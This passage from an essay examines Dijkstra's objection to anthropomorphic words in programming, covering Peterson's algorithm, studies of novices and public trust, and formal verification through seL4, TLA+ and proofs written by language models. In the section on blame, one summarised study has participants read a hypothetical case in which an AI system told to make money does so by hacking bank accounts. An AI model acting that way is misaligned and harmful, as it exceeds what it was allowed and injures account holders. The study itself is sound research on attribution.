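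A computer can follow many more executions than a person can, and it need not follow each one separately, because different orderings often lead to the same state and what can happen next depends only on the state. In Peterson's algorithm, each of the two processes is at one of five lines and the three variables have two values each, so there are at most 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 200 states, even though the processes can run forever. SPIN is a program that searches all the states a small model can reach. *Peterson's solution to the mutual exclusion problem*, a short model written for SPIN, counts the processes inside the critical section and asserts that a process which has just entered is the only one there. There are still too many executions for a person to follow, but whether a machine can check them all depends on the number of states, which grows quickly as one adds processes and variables.

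### What the text leaves out

The two invariants don't show that either process ever prints. A program in which both processes wait forever would satisfy them too. One also has to prove progress, meaning that a waiting process eventually gets the printer if the other always releases it eventually.

For Peterson's algorithm, the natural argument follows events in time. Process 0 can be kept waiting only while `flag[1]` is true and `turn` is 1. Process 1 can't also be waiting, because that would require `turn` to be 0. So process 1 enters its critical section, finishes and sets `flag[1]` to false. It may set `flag[1]` to true again before process 0 repeats its test, but it then sets `turn` to 0 and has to wait. Process 0 enters at its next test.

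This is operational reasoning, and specialists in proofs from the program text have also relied on it. Wim Feijen and Netty van Gasteren developed a method of designing concurrent programs from their invariants. According to Goldson and Dongol, its proofs of progress came only after the design was finished and were "operational in nature", so Goldson and Dongol added a logic of progress. But van der Sommen, Feijen and van Gasteren (1997) avoided operational reasoning altogether in *Peterson's mutual exclusion algorithm revisited*. They derived Peterson's algorithm from the requirement that each process makes progress, using only formal logic and an established theory of proofs for concurrent programs. A flag can go down and up again between two tests, which complicates the derivation. They handled this with a variant function, which serves the same purpose as `n - k` in the summing loop.

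A proof from the program text also assumes that the machine behaves as the rules of proof require. Peterson's algorithm works only if each process can read the new value of the other's flag as soon as it is set. On many modern processors, a new value can take a moment to reach the other processors, so each process may still read the other's flag as false. Both then enter the critical section, even though the proof is correct. Programmers prevent this with special instructions that delay the read until the new value has arrived. Lamport, Perl and Weihl concluded in *When Does a Correct Mutual Exclusion Algorithm Guarantee Mutual Exclusion* that conventional algorithms had never achieved mutual exclusion, if this means that two processes are never in the critical section at the same time.

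David Parnas, a software engineer who took part in the 1989 debate, pointed out that careful review can find a mistake in the mathematics, but only testing can reveal that a component doesn't match the mathematical model. This refutes Dijkstra's suggestion that one can ignore executions altogether, but not his preference for proofs from the program text. Whether programmers can write an exact specification is a separate dispute.

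### From "invites" to "forces"

The weakest part of Dijkstra's argument is the inference from the words programmers use to how they think. In 1985, he said that the metaphor "invites you to identify yourself" with the processes, and he concluded that using it "forces one" to reason operationally. But programmers can use the metaphor without identifying with the processes, so at most, mental words make operational reasoning more tempting. By 1988 he thought the metaphor "effectively prevents" any other approach, but he never explained why programmers could not use it and still reason in other ways.

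A tendency might still justify a ban if it were strong and the words had no use. Experiments would be needed to measure how strongly mental words affect thinking. The words don't force anyone into operational reasoning, since in the printer example the same programmer can use the story to find the algorithm and the invariants to check it. Wilcox called a variable `victim` and had a machine verify the proof. Shankar (2014), in *Lock using Peterson's Algorithm*, borrows "hungry", "eating" and "thinking" from the dining philosophers and gives each word an exact meaning, as Dijkstra had. For example, a process is hungry if it has an ongoing request for the lock, which is the permission to go in. Some mental words, such as "knows", have exact definitions that don't require anyone to follow an execution.

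Avoiding mental words doesn't prevent operational reasoning either. The table of the faulty run contains no mental words, yet it is entirely operational. In 1988 Dijkstra attacked a piece of teaching software because it displayed computations on the screen as they evolved, and he predicted permanent mental damage for most students who used it. His objection had nothing to do with how the software described programs. For his own introductory course, he proposed a programming language that nobody had implemented on campus, so that students couldn't run their programs. This remedy is drastic, but it addresses operational reasoning more directly than fining people for using words like "wants".

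William Scherlis, an advocate of formal methods from Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best reply to the ban in the 1989 debate. He agreed that proofs should have a central role in programming and in teaching it, but he was troubled by the suggestion that programmers should avoid certain ways of thinking. He thought a good problem solver has many methods, including "informal operational intuition", and the maturity to choose between them. Scherlis wanted to separate the qualities a finished program must have from how someone arrives at it. Programmers could use whatever helped them, as long as the result came with the required specifications and proofs. He also asked why Dijkstra, if he wanted to get rid of operational thinking, insisted on teaching an imperative language, which consists of commands to change one thing after another.

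Scherlis thought intuition had limits. He accepted that the domino puzzle calls for reasoning from the definition, and he added that programmers must understand how parallel systems actually compute. The swapped lines show what can happen when they don't. The intuition behind those lines is no worse than the intuition behind Peterson's program, so the programmer needs something better than intuition to tell the two programs apart.

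Richard Karp, a leading designer of algorithms, argued in the same debate that mathematicians discover truths by trial and error, with the help of pictures, analogies and intuitions about time and space. Dijkstra replied that the form of a theorem strongly guides the search for its proof. He had tried to demonstrate this in *Finding the correctness proof of a concurrent program*. The paper discusses a program in which any number of processes jointly solve a set of equations, one for each process. Each process lowers its flag if its equation holds. Otherwise it corrects its own value, after which other equations may no longer hold, and then raises every process's flag, one at a time. The processes stop when all the flags are down.

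Dijkstra had to prove that all the equations then hold. The obvious invariant is that either some flag is up or all the equations hold, but he found it too awkward to prove directly. He looked for a stronger statement that would be easier to handle, and derived it almost entirely from the shape of the formulas. This shows that a programmer can discover a proof without a story, but Dijkstra also needed to show that such stories do harm.

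Lamport's comments describe how one algorithm was discovered in practice. In the spring of 1976, he spent an afternoon a week at Dijkstra's house with Dijkstra and his colleague Carel Scholten, "working, talking, and drinking beer". The algorithm in Lamport's article came out of one of those afternoons, and Lamport could no longer be sure who had contributed what. The proof took much more careful work, and nobody has to justify an algorithm by how someone first thought of it.

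Even so, two participants in the debate agreed with Dijkstra about vocabulary. Hamming wanted to suppress all anthropomorphic words because they mislead beginners. This reason is more modest than Dijkstra's and would leave experienced programmers free to talk as they like.

Parnas went further, recalling that his engineering teachers had repeatedly shown their students the folly of anthropomorphic analogies. A capacitor stores electric charge on two plates with a gap between them, and according to Parnas no engineer talks about "how much the electrons want to get to the other side". Engineers calculate the strength of the electric field between the plates and look for where it is greatest. Parnas surely exaggerated, since his teachers would hardly have needed to repeat the lesson if nobody talked that way. But in his account, nobody had to fine the students for such talk, because they had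 little use for it once they learned to calculate the field.

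## Whether mental words change how people think

Dijkstra had no data for his premise that mental words lead programmers to imagine a program as it runs, but researchers have studied such words since the 1980s. Most of them were asking other questions, such as why beginners make certain mistakes or whether a product description makes people trust the product too much.

### Beginners who expect to be understood

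Pea (1986), in *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming*, argued that many beginners' errors stem from a "superbug", the assumption that a hidden mind somewhere in the programming language can work out what the programmer meant. He reported such errors in learners from primary school to college age, whatever programming language they used. He divided the errors into three classes: parallelism, intentionality and egocentrism.

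A learner with the parallelism bug thinks that several lines can be active at once. Suppose she adds one line to the loop that sums a list:

```
total = 0; k = 0
if total > 10: print("over ten")
while k != n:
    total = total + a[k]
    k = k + 1
```

For the list 4, 7, 1, `total` passes 10 after the second number, and the learner expects the message to appear then, as if the new line checked `total` continuously. But the machine runs that test only once, while `total` is still 0. The intentionality bug is crediting the program with a purpose. For instance, a learner who names a variable `largest` may expect it to end up holding the largest number. The egocentrism bug is leaving out whatever seems too obvious to mention. If learners omit `k = k + 1` because the next number obviously comes next, the machine adds `a[0]` forever.

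This supports Dijkstra less than it seems to. Pea traced the errors to a belief, but classifying errors can't show that mental words caused the belief. A child who has never heard a teacher say that the computer "wants" something may still expect it to understand her, because the people she talks to do.

The remedy also doesn't fit Dijkstra's argument, because these beginners need more operational reasoning, at least to start with. Those who expected a message halfway through the loop failed to follow the machine step by step, and tracing the run on paper would correct them at once. Benedict du Boulay, whose account of beginners' difficulties also dates from 1986, wanted them to learn about a "notional machine", an idealised computer that does exactly what the programming language's constructs imply. Someone learning BASIC would learn to work a BASIC machine and could ignore the electronics.

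Novices also have difficulties that don't involve belief in a hidden mind. In *Learning and Teaching Programming*, Robins, Rountree and Rountree (2003) reviewed the research on novices and found trouble with basic program design, the complexity of certain language features and the "fragility" of what novices know.

Seymour Papert, who helped create the programming language Logo for children, encouraged what Dijkstra warned against. Logo's best-known feature is the turtle, a small robot or on-screen pointer that draws a line as it moves, and Papert wanted children to imagine themselves in its place. *Mental models to support competence in computer programming* (2018) explains his view that children already know a great deal about how their own bodies move and can debug a program more effectively if the problem draws on that knowledge. Papert called this "body syntonic".

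For example, a child who has learned that the corners of an equilateral triangle measure 60 degrees may try to draw one by telling the turtle to go forward 100 steps and turn right 60 degrees, three times over. The turtle draws half a hexagon instead. If the child walks the triangle herself, she finds that she has to turn 120 degrees at each corner. She may also notice that she ends up facing the way she started, so her turns must add up to 360 degrees. This gives her the turn for any regular polygon, such as 72 degrees for a pentagon. She has found a general truth, of the kind Dijkstra valued, by identifying with the machine.

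Papert and Pea don't really contradict each other. Papert's turtle is a stupid creature that does exactly as it is told, and a child who plays its part has to be equally literal. Pea's superbug is the belief that the machine is clever. Both involve thinking of the machine as somebody, but only the superbug leads to the errors Pea described. So beginners' beliefs about what the machine can do probably matter more than whether they think of it as a person. Testing the effect of the words themselves would require teaching two groups the same material, one with mental words and one without, and comparing their errors.

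### Why experts do it anyway

Programmers keep using mental words after they learn how machines work, so the habit is not only a beginner's mistake. Blackwell (2006), in *Metaphors we Program By*, studied the official documentation of the programming language Java, expecting to find mainly spatial images. After a smaller pilot, he read about 5,500 lines sentence by sentence, then used a program to count the words in another 20,000 lines. He found spatial images, but he also found components described as assuming, considering, intending and desiring. Other passages described components as colluding with one another, owning and trading data, and being "malevolent" or "graceful".

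Blackwell also noticed that the documentation mostly describes programs as agents that act and change over time, and seldom states relations between the data. It therefore shows both habits Dijkstra complained about, which were treating programs as if they had minds and explaining them through their actions. But the two habits could occur together without one causing the other. Java programs consist largely of commands to change things, so writers have good reason to describe actions whether or not they attribute minds to the programs.

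One word on Blackwell's list even supports the other side. He classed "contract" as a legal metaphor, in which components belong to a society with laws. In Java, a contract is a set of conditions that a component must satisfy however it works internally. The contract for comparing two items, for example, requires that if the first comes before the second, the second comes after the first. This requirement is part of a specification, and a reader can understand it without following an execution.

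Blackwell acknowledged weaknesses in his method. He classified the words alone, and in the largest part of the material his counting program ignored their context. In an earlier version he mistakenly counted "import", a Java keyword, as a term from economics. His study is good evidence that professionals write this way, but he did not intend it to show how it affects their reasoning.

*Anthropomorphization*, an entry in the Jargon File (2003), a glossary of programmers' slang, says that hackers (in the older sense of skilled and enthusiastic programmers) know the things they work on aren't alive. They still say that "the protocol handler got confused" or that two circuit cards fight over a signal. The entry gives three explanations for this habit and says all three are correct.

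One is that hackers have a mechanical view of people. If a human being is a biological machine that can have intentions, it is a small step to say that a program has them too. The entry even calls it defensible to say that a dropped stone wants to move towards the centre of the earth, which was Dijkstra's example of an explanation that explains nothing. By this account, hackers talk about machines as people and about people as machines, two habits that Dijkstra thought went together.

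Another explanation is that the human qualities belong to the programmer. On this view, "It got confused" means that the programmer was confused about what the machine should do and the code reflected that confusion. The Jargon File says that programmers talk this way to get enough distance to look at the mistake calmly, not to escape responsibility. Blackwell had a similar idea about Java. In the 5,500 lines he read closely, the writers addressed the reader directly only about ten times. He suggested that they used their components as "social proxies", attributing to a class the requirements and preferences they would otherwise have to state as their own.

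The last explanation is that people use mental words out of humility, to admit that simple rules can produce behaviour their writers don't fully understand.

Wheeler (2013), in *Don't anthropomorphize computers, they hate that*, rejected the mechanical explanation, partly because hackers with religious views of human beings talk the same way. He saw some merit in the other two explanations but thought there was a simpler one. People have spent a long time developing languages for discussing what other people do, think and want, and nobody designed those languages for computers. He compared "the program got confused" with "the program executed a different path than the one expected by the program's programmer".

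The comparison is a little unfair, since few programmers would say the second sentence. They could say "the program took the wrong branch", which is only two words longer than Wheeler's short version and shows a colleague where to look. Still, Wheeler is probably right that mental words are convenient, which would explain why people who know better keep using them.

Wheeler relied on experiments by Saeed Dehnadi and Richard Bornat to show that programmers who use mental words know better than to take them literally. The experiments were supposed to show that people can learn to program only if they accept that the machine follows meaningless rules. Bornat withdrew the boldest of these claims in 2014, but Wheeler hardly needed them. Anyone who has got a large program to work must have accepted that the machine follows rules, and many of them still say that it gets confused. The words are therefore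 a poor sign of what a speaker believes, which counts against Dijkstra's 1975 view that they are a symptom of immaturity. His later claim that the words do damage could still be true.

### How common the words have become

*AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) measures anthropomorphic language without a predefined list of words. In a sentence about an algorithm, for example, the method hides the words "the algorithm", and a language model estimates how likely the gap is to contain a human pronoun such as "he" or "she", and how likely it is to contain "it". The score is the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. At 0 the two are equally likely, and at 1 the human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely. The average for a random sample of sentences from the paper's material was −3.28, which means "it" was about 27 times as likely.

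They applied the measure to about 600,000 abstracts of computer science and statistics papers from 2007 to 2023. Scores rose over time, and papers about language models scored higher than others. News headlines about the research scored higher than the abstracts. Papers on programming languages, the field closest to Dijkstra's own, scored among the lowest. This is weak evidence that he persuaded the field, because its papers are largely about notations and proofs, which few writers would call "she" anyway.

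Two of the researchers checked the measure by judging 400 sentences without seeing the scores. The sentences they considered anthropomorphic were more likely to score above average. But the score reflects how much a sentence sounds like one about a person, regardless of what its author believes. One high-scoring sentence begins "Large language models don't actually think". Another, written in ordinary engineering prose, says that a system must decide whether to admit a job or reject it.

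Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, simplified the measure by counting abstracts with at least one sentence that scored above 0.

| Abstracts | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science, January 2023 to December 2024 | 34% | 40% |
| Those that mention large language models, same period | over 40% | 48% |
| Computational linguistics, 2007 to 2022 | 5% | 11% |

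Within computational linguistics, papers on interpretability had one of the highest rates of anthropomorphic language, so researchers who study the internal workings of models use it at least as much as their colleagues.

Ibrahim and Cheng think the words reflect a deeper habit of thinking of models as human, which limits what researchers try. For instance, people often reason in words, so researchers got language models to write out their reasoning step by step, which improved results on difficult problems. But a model can also feed its internal numbers back in as the next input without turning them into words first. Ibrahim and Cheng believe researchers have neglected such methods because no person works that way.

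Ibrahim and Cheng's argument comes close to Dijkstra's claim, since they think experts overlook a better method because they picture the machine as a person. But they argue from examples, and some of the examples favor the habit. They credit it with inspiring the step-by-step method, and they want researchers to use both approaches. Their counts measure how often anthropomorphic language occurs, but don't connect it with what any particular researcher tried or failed to try. They also rely on earlier work for the premise that language structures thinking, which is what Dijkstra needed to show.

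### Trust

Critics of anthropomorphic language about AI usually worry about its effect on the public. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two shopping assistants. They wrote two short descriptions of each product, one with human terms and one without. For every pair, the 954 participants saw one product described in human terms and the other described plainly, and chose which they would trust more.

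When people thought of themselves as the user, they chose the product described in human terms 2,544 times (51%) and the one described plainly 2,441 times (49%). This difference could easily be chance. With so many choices, an overall preference would probably have shown up if it had moved the split more than two or three percentage points from even.

In the first of two rounds, people chose the product described with mental words in the narrow sense, such as "know" and "decide", about 56% of the time. For the second round, Inie and colleagues moved each kind of wording to different products. The mental words lost their advantage, while the recommender systems and personal assistants they had described in the first round did well again with another kind of wording. People seem to have been responding to something about those products. The first round alone would have looked like decent evidence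 that mental words increase trust.

Participants who knew a lot about computers responded to the wording much like those who knew little. The experiment was limited because participants couldn't use the products, so it measured what they said about trust and not whether they would follow bad advice. Some also said they distrusted both products and had picked the one that could do less harm.

Hou and colleagues gave each of their 815 participants seven or eight pages of edited articles, about either language models or recommendation systems, and asked them questions about AI before and after reading. In one version of a passage, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

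The researchers compared the changes in opinion using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the wordings on 12 of 13 outcomes, including whether AI is good for society and whether people might lose control of it. The result for the remaining outcome, on AI as a teacher, was inconclusive. Readers of the anthropomorphic articles about language models also didn't start using more such language themselves.

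A null result like this could mean that one reading session is too little to change anyone's mind. Hou and colleagues therefore had another group read articles about the catastrophic dangers of AI. Those readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. A single session can therefore change people's views, and the content of the articles affected readers far more than the choice of verbs did.

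Each version started with 200 participants, and the researchers excluded anyone who did badly on a comprehension test. For language models, this removed 38 readers of the plain version and only 25 readers of the anthropomorphic one. That is consistent with the Jargon File's suggestion that thinking of a system as a person can make it easier to understand. But the difference may well be due to chance, and for recommendation systems the numbers were almost equal (10 and 9).

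Hou and colleagues point out that years of exposure to mental words might have an effect that one session doesn't. Their participants had presumably already heard a lot of talk about thinking machines, and a few pages of careful prose are unlikely to undo its influence. Neither experiment measured reliance, meaning what people do when a system gives them an answer that may be wrong.

### Blame

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* repeats a warning from Placani, who has written about anthropomorphism as a fallacy. People who say "the AI decided" may blame the system instead of the company that built it. The warning is plausible, but it is based on argument rather than measurement.

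Hou and colleagues described harms involving AI and asked participants to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility. The wording of the articles participants read made no detectable difference to the rankings, even though some of the plain passages named companies as the ones using the systems to influence people. But the articles about catastrophe, included as a check on the method, didn't shift the rankings of users and developers either. Perhaps these rankings are hard to change with any text, in which case the experiment is weaker evidence about blame than about general attitudes.

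In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They blamed the system more than the user, with average ratings of 78.4 and 45. But nobody read a version with different wording, such as one in which a program produced commands that transferred the money, so the ratings can't show how much of the blame came from the wording and how much from the events.

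Blaming a machine also does not necessarily replace blaming people, so a company that blames its AI might still be held responsible. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments, which had mixed results. When a person and an automated system shared the driving and both made mistakes, participants in one experiment blamed the automated driver less, while those in another blamed it more. In a third, respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines had caused, and expected the developers to pay more.

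### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests Dijkstra's claim that mental words make experienced programmers worse at reasoning about whether a program is correct. Pea studied beginners. The experiments on wording measured trust, blame and opinions among members of the public. Blackwell studied professionals, but only how they write.

Researchers could easily test Dijkstra's claim by giving experienced programmers the faulty version of Peterson's algorithm, with its first two lines swapped, and asking whether both processes can ever be at the printer together. Half of the programmers would get variables called `interested` and `victim` and a comment about two polite processes that give way to each other. The other half would get neutral names and a comment with the same information in plain terms. If Dijkstra was right, fewer people in the first half would find the fault.

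The comment about the polite processes uses mental words and also tells a story in the order of events, though, and Dijkstra tended not to separate the two. A fair test would vary them separately, because a comment can tell the story without mental words ("process 0 sets its flag, then sets `turn` to 1"), or use mental words to state an invariant ("the flag is up whenever the process is interested or inside"). If only the stories did harm, Dijkstra would have been right about operational reasoning but wrong about the vocabulary. He was also talking about the habits of a whole profession, and a test lasting one afternoon might miss an effect that takes years to build up.

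## What the argument assumes about specifications

Someone who reasons from a program's text needs a statement to prove about it. For the summing loop, the statement was that `total` ends up equal to the sum of the list, and for the printer, it was that two processes never use it at once. Each fits in one sentence, and hardly anyone would dispute that it is what the programmer wants. Dijkstra assumed that programmers could also get such a statement for the larger programs they write at work. In the 1989 debate that Denning published, five of the seven colleagues who replied to Dijkstra doubted this.

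### A rectangle at the edge of the window

Terry Winograd tried to imagine a formal specification of the drawing program he used. To draw a rectangle in such a program, the user typically presses the mouse button at one corner, drags the cursor to the opposite corner and lets go. Winograd asked what should happen if the cursor leaves the window during the drag. He didn't see how anyone could address this while following Dijkstra's advice to reason about programs without mentioning their behaviour, and he concluded that programmers must learn to think well in operational terms.

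But his question has several exact answers. Suppose the window is 400 units wide and 300 high, with positions measured from its top left corner. The user presses the button at (350, 100) and releases it at (450, 150), which is 50 units beyond the right edge.

| Possible rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The second corner is the point in the window nearest to the cursor | A rectangle 50 wide and 50 high |
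| Leaving the window cancels the drawing | No rectangle |
| The second corner is wherever the cursor is | A rectangle 100 wide and 50 high, half of it out of view |

Any of these rules could go into a specification, and a programmer could then try to prove from the program's text that it follows the rule. So the example doesn't show that a drawing program is impossible to specify. The specification does have to state that the press comes before the release, but these are the user's actions. It need not mention the order in which the program updates its variables.

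Winograd was right that the hard work comes earlier. No proof can help a designer choose between the three rules. The designer would choose by imagining somebody drawing or, better, by watching somebody try. The designer also has to notice that there is a choice to make. If nobody thinks of a hand slipping past the edge, the specification will omit that case, and a program can satisfy the specification and still do something absurd.

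### Discovering what a program should do

Karp objected that people work out what a large program should do while they are building it. He quoted two colleagues with experience of large systems. Richard Fateman described programming as a process of discovery that starts from an incomplete statement of the goal. John Ousterhout thought large programs tend to be "inherently unspecifiable", because people lack even a clear notion of how they should behave. He and his colleagues had spent much of the previous two years fixing bugs caused by their own mistaken ideas about what Sprite, an operating system, should do.

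"Unspecifiable" is too strong for this evidence. Developers who recognise a behaviour as a mistake can add what they learned to a specification, although Ousterhout's difficulty was that they learned it late.

Maarten van Emden, who worked on programming languages, made the objection more carefully. He liked Dijkstra's proposed course and agreed that formal specifications and proofs would bring great improvements. But he thought they would eliminate only the minor part of the trouble with software, because people don't really know what they want from a complex system. One way to find out is to write a specification, derive a program from it and run the program. Often the program does exactly what the specification requires, and people then realise they wanted something else. Van Emden would have taught students to run programs "to debug the specifications".

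Even a program that somebody has proved correct is worth running, because running it can reveal that they proved the wrong thing. Students in Dijkstra's course could not have discovered such a mistake, because the language they used was unimplemented.

Hamming rejected most of Dijkstra's mathematical programme, although he supported the ban on anthropomorphic words. He thought proving a program before running it applies to "a paper program on a paper machine". Starting from an exact description makes sense for a compiler if the programming language has a mathematical definition. In most engineering, however, the requirements depend partly on what turns out to be feasible. He added that even mathematicians often adjust their theorems to the proofs they can find.

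Hamming wanted the ban only because he thought the words mislead beginners. His position is consistent, and it shows that someone can favour the ban without wanting formal specifications. But the case for the ban then rests entirely on the claim about beginners, for which Hamming offered no evidence.

### The firewall

In a collective reply to his critics, Dijkstra admitted that the choice of a specification may be far from obvious, but he thought it clearly served as a "logical firewall" between two problems. The "pleasantness problem" is whether people would like to have a machine that meets the specification, and the "correctness problem" is how to design such a machine. He recommended psychology and experimentation for the first and symbol manipulation for the second.

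In the drawing program, the choice between the three rules is a pleasantness problem. The first rule makes the rectangle 50 units wide, and if the designer has chosen it and a user is annoyed by the result, the designer should reconsider the rule. If the rectangle comes out 60 units wide, the programmer has made an error, whatever the user thinks. Watching people draw can't establish that the program handles every possible drag correctly.

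This largely answers van Emden, and it answers Karp in principle. Even if people revise a specification after running the program, each version still separates the two problems. Van Emden's own procedure relies on this separation, because a disappointing run shows that the specification is wrong only if the program meets it. But Dijkstra left out the work of keeping the proof up to date. If the goal changes every week, somebody may have to repair the proof every week, and Karp thought the detail in a formal proof was already "beyond the limits of human toleration".

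The reply also weakens the case against mental words, which Dijkstra wanted to ban because they lead to operational reasoning. Anyone who works on the pleasantness problem by experiment has to think about what happens when the program runs. A designer might say, "The program thinks you've finished when you let go of the button." That is a reasonable way to discuss how the program will seem to a user, and Dijkstra's argument gives the designer no reason to avoid it, as long as the specification then states that releasing the button completes the rectangle.

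He pointed out that his proposal concerned only an introductory course and that a full curriculum would contain more. That is a fair defence of the course, but the fines applied to the whole department, including colleagues who might have been teaching students how to design drawing programs.

### A proof about an operating system

The seL4 kernel is probably the best-known program to which people have applied something like Dijkstra's method in full. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has complete control of the hardware, so an error in it can affect every other program on the machine. In *Correct OS kernel?*, Klein explains the idea behind the project by saying that programs are "just mathematics in the end", a view Dijkstra would have shared.

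The research group behind the kernel, Trustworthy Systems, gives these figures:

| Part of the project | Size |
|---|---|
| Kernel code in C | 8,700 lines, of which the proof covers 7,500 |
| Assembly code | 600 lines, none of it covered |
| Proof | 200,000 lines, or roughly 3,500 printed pages |
| Total effort, including design and new tools | About 25 person-years |

This is about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of C. People wrote the proof, and a program called Isabelle checked it. According to slides from the Australian research institute NICTA (2009), where the group worked, verifying the kernel took 12 person-years and developing general frameworks for such proofs took another 10. Writing the first version in C took two weeks. NICTA estimated that repeating the verification for a similar kernel would take 6 person-years, while building one by traditional engineering takes 4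 to 6.

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. One part of the kernel, the scheduler, decides which of several activities, or threads, runs next. At the most abstract level, it may pick any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread that does nothing. The middle level requires it to search from the highest priority to the lowest. The third level is the C code. The team proved that the middle level allows everything the C code can do, and that the abstract level allows everything the middle level can do.

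The abstract rule for the scheduler shows how little a proof can establish if the specification is weak. A kernel that always picked the idle thread would satisfy the rule and be useless, so someone who knew only that the scheduler met its abstract specification would not know whether it ever ran a program. The developers deliberately left the policy open at this level and fixed it at the next.

NICTA reported 16 bugs found by testing. Verification found 160 more in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. The team spent two months on debugging and testing and many years on verification, so these counts are not a fair comparison of the two methods. Van Emden expected people to find specification errors by running programs, but here people found many of them by attempting a proof. An attempted proof can expose a conflict between the specification and the design,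 but not a mistake that the two share.

The project also gives some idea of how much work changing requirements takes. After verifying an early version, the team added interrupts and several other features that affected most of the kernel. Redoing the proof took 1.5 to 2 person-years. Adjusting it for a small, independent addition took less than a week. Karp's worry was therefore justified for large changes.

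The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes later work that removed some of these assumptions by proving that the kernel's binary code does what the C code means. The team also proved that the kernel enforces its rules about which programs may access what.

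The seL4 developers used anthropomorphic terms. If the kernel has to pause halfway through deleting an object, it records its progress in a "zombie". Threads "wait" for replies, and the proof relies on exact statements about when they are waiting. These terms didn't prevent the developers from proving more than 150 invariants, though one successful project can't show that such terms never slow anyone down.

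### Checking designs at Amazon

Few companies can spend years proving that a program is correct. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, adopted a less time-consuming method. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014) report in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* that since 2011 its engineers have used formal specifications and model checking on difficult design problems in critical systems. The engineers wrote the specifications in Lamport's language TLA+.

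An engineer describes the states in which a system can start, the steps it can take and the properties that must always hold. A program then checks the states that a small version of the system can reach for any that break a property, much as SPIN does for Peterson's algorithm. The engineer gets an exact statement of the design without having to write a proof.

Rare sequences of events matter a great deal at Amazon's scale. Its storage service S3 was handling 1.1 million requests per second in 2013, according to Wadler (2019), in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*. At that rate, a combination of events that occurs once in a billion requests will occur about every 15 minutes. A programmer who imagines a few plausible runs will probably miss it, as with the swapped lines in the printer example. Wadler quotes Amazon's engineers, who reported that they had kept subtle but serious bugs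 out of production in several cases, and that they valued being able to check quickly whether a far-reaching design change was safe.

Amazon's engineers were describing their own successes, and they had no matched group of projects without TLA+ for comparison. Still, the company kept using TLA+, and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023) counts dozens of projects over more than ten years.

This only partly supports Dijkstra. He was right that specifying exactly what a system must do is worth the effort, even for large commercial systems. But the engineers check a model of the design, not the code, which can contain its own errors. They also check it by going through cases, which Dijkstra thought was hopelessly inefficient for people, though a computer can do it without getting tired or identifying with what it checks.

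A model can also miss bugs if its assumptions are wrong. The TLA+ Foundation's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺* describes similar work at Intel. In the areas that engineers had formally checked early on, only one bug in the chips' internal design reached finished silicon. It was missed because the engineers had accepted an unfounded claim that one part of the chip would never interact with certain others.

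### Proofs written by language models

In 1989 Karp called the prospects for automatically producing correctness proofs "rather bleak". Dijkstra expected the informal mathematics of the day to be obsolete in about 50 years, but he thought people would learn to manipulate symbols themselves. Neither foresaw that language models would write the proofs.

Early systems mostly filled in missing steps for short programs. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 3.5, already an old model, to add invariants and other annotations to Dafny programs. The system removed unnecessary invariants, suggested general proof strategies and rejected any answer that changed the program's logic. It raised the share of correct proofs on a standard set of problems from 70% to 86%.

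Programming contests provide harder problems. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, collected 1,006 of them in the programming language Rust, each with a specification, a correct program and a proof. The strongest of the ten models they tested was GPT-5.5, which had these success rates on the first attempt:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the program from a description in English | 97.51% |
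| Write the specification from the same description | 57.16% |
| Write the proof, given the specification and the program | 13.82% |
| Write all three from the description | 6.76% |

When the model could read the error messages and try again up to ten times, it proved 48.5% of a sample of 200 problems. For a short time, proofs looked like the main obstacle.

In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the programs and specifications into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Claude Opus 5.5 then proved all 1,325 resulting theorems in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The model could test its drafts without limit, and 944 proofs passed the first official check.

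Serbanuta and colleagues work for the company that makes the verifier, and their result depends on whether they translated the specifications faithfully. They ran 658 translated specifications against the benchmark's tests. They reviewed most of the others, but only a sample of 40 from two groups containing 178 specifications. They found no errors. They also gave the same model, in the benchmark's original format, the 50 problems with the longest published proofs, and it solved 49 within ten attempts. The model may have seen those proofs in training, but even so, finding a proof is probably no longer the main obstacle for programs of this size (a median of 33 lines).

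*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes two general-purpose models that failed to prove a sample theorem from a larger system, seL4. They recognised the context but misused one of seL4's own proof tools. Those attempts predate Opus 5.5, so they are weak evidence about what the newest models can do.

Complete specifications are still hard to write. One VeriContest problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or -1 twice if the number is absent. The original specification accepted the answer -9 and -8 because it did not require each position to be at least -1. Xie and colleagues found 60 incomplete specifications like this among those that experts had already reviewed. They turned the specifications into programs and ran them on wrong answers, much as van Emden had recommended.

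If nobody checks the specification, "verified" can mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no statement of what their output should be. Dafny had checked other things, such as that the programs stop, and the earlier system did not require a general statement about the output. The programs might well have been correct, but the acceptance rate was not evidence of that.

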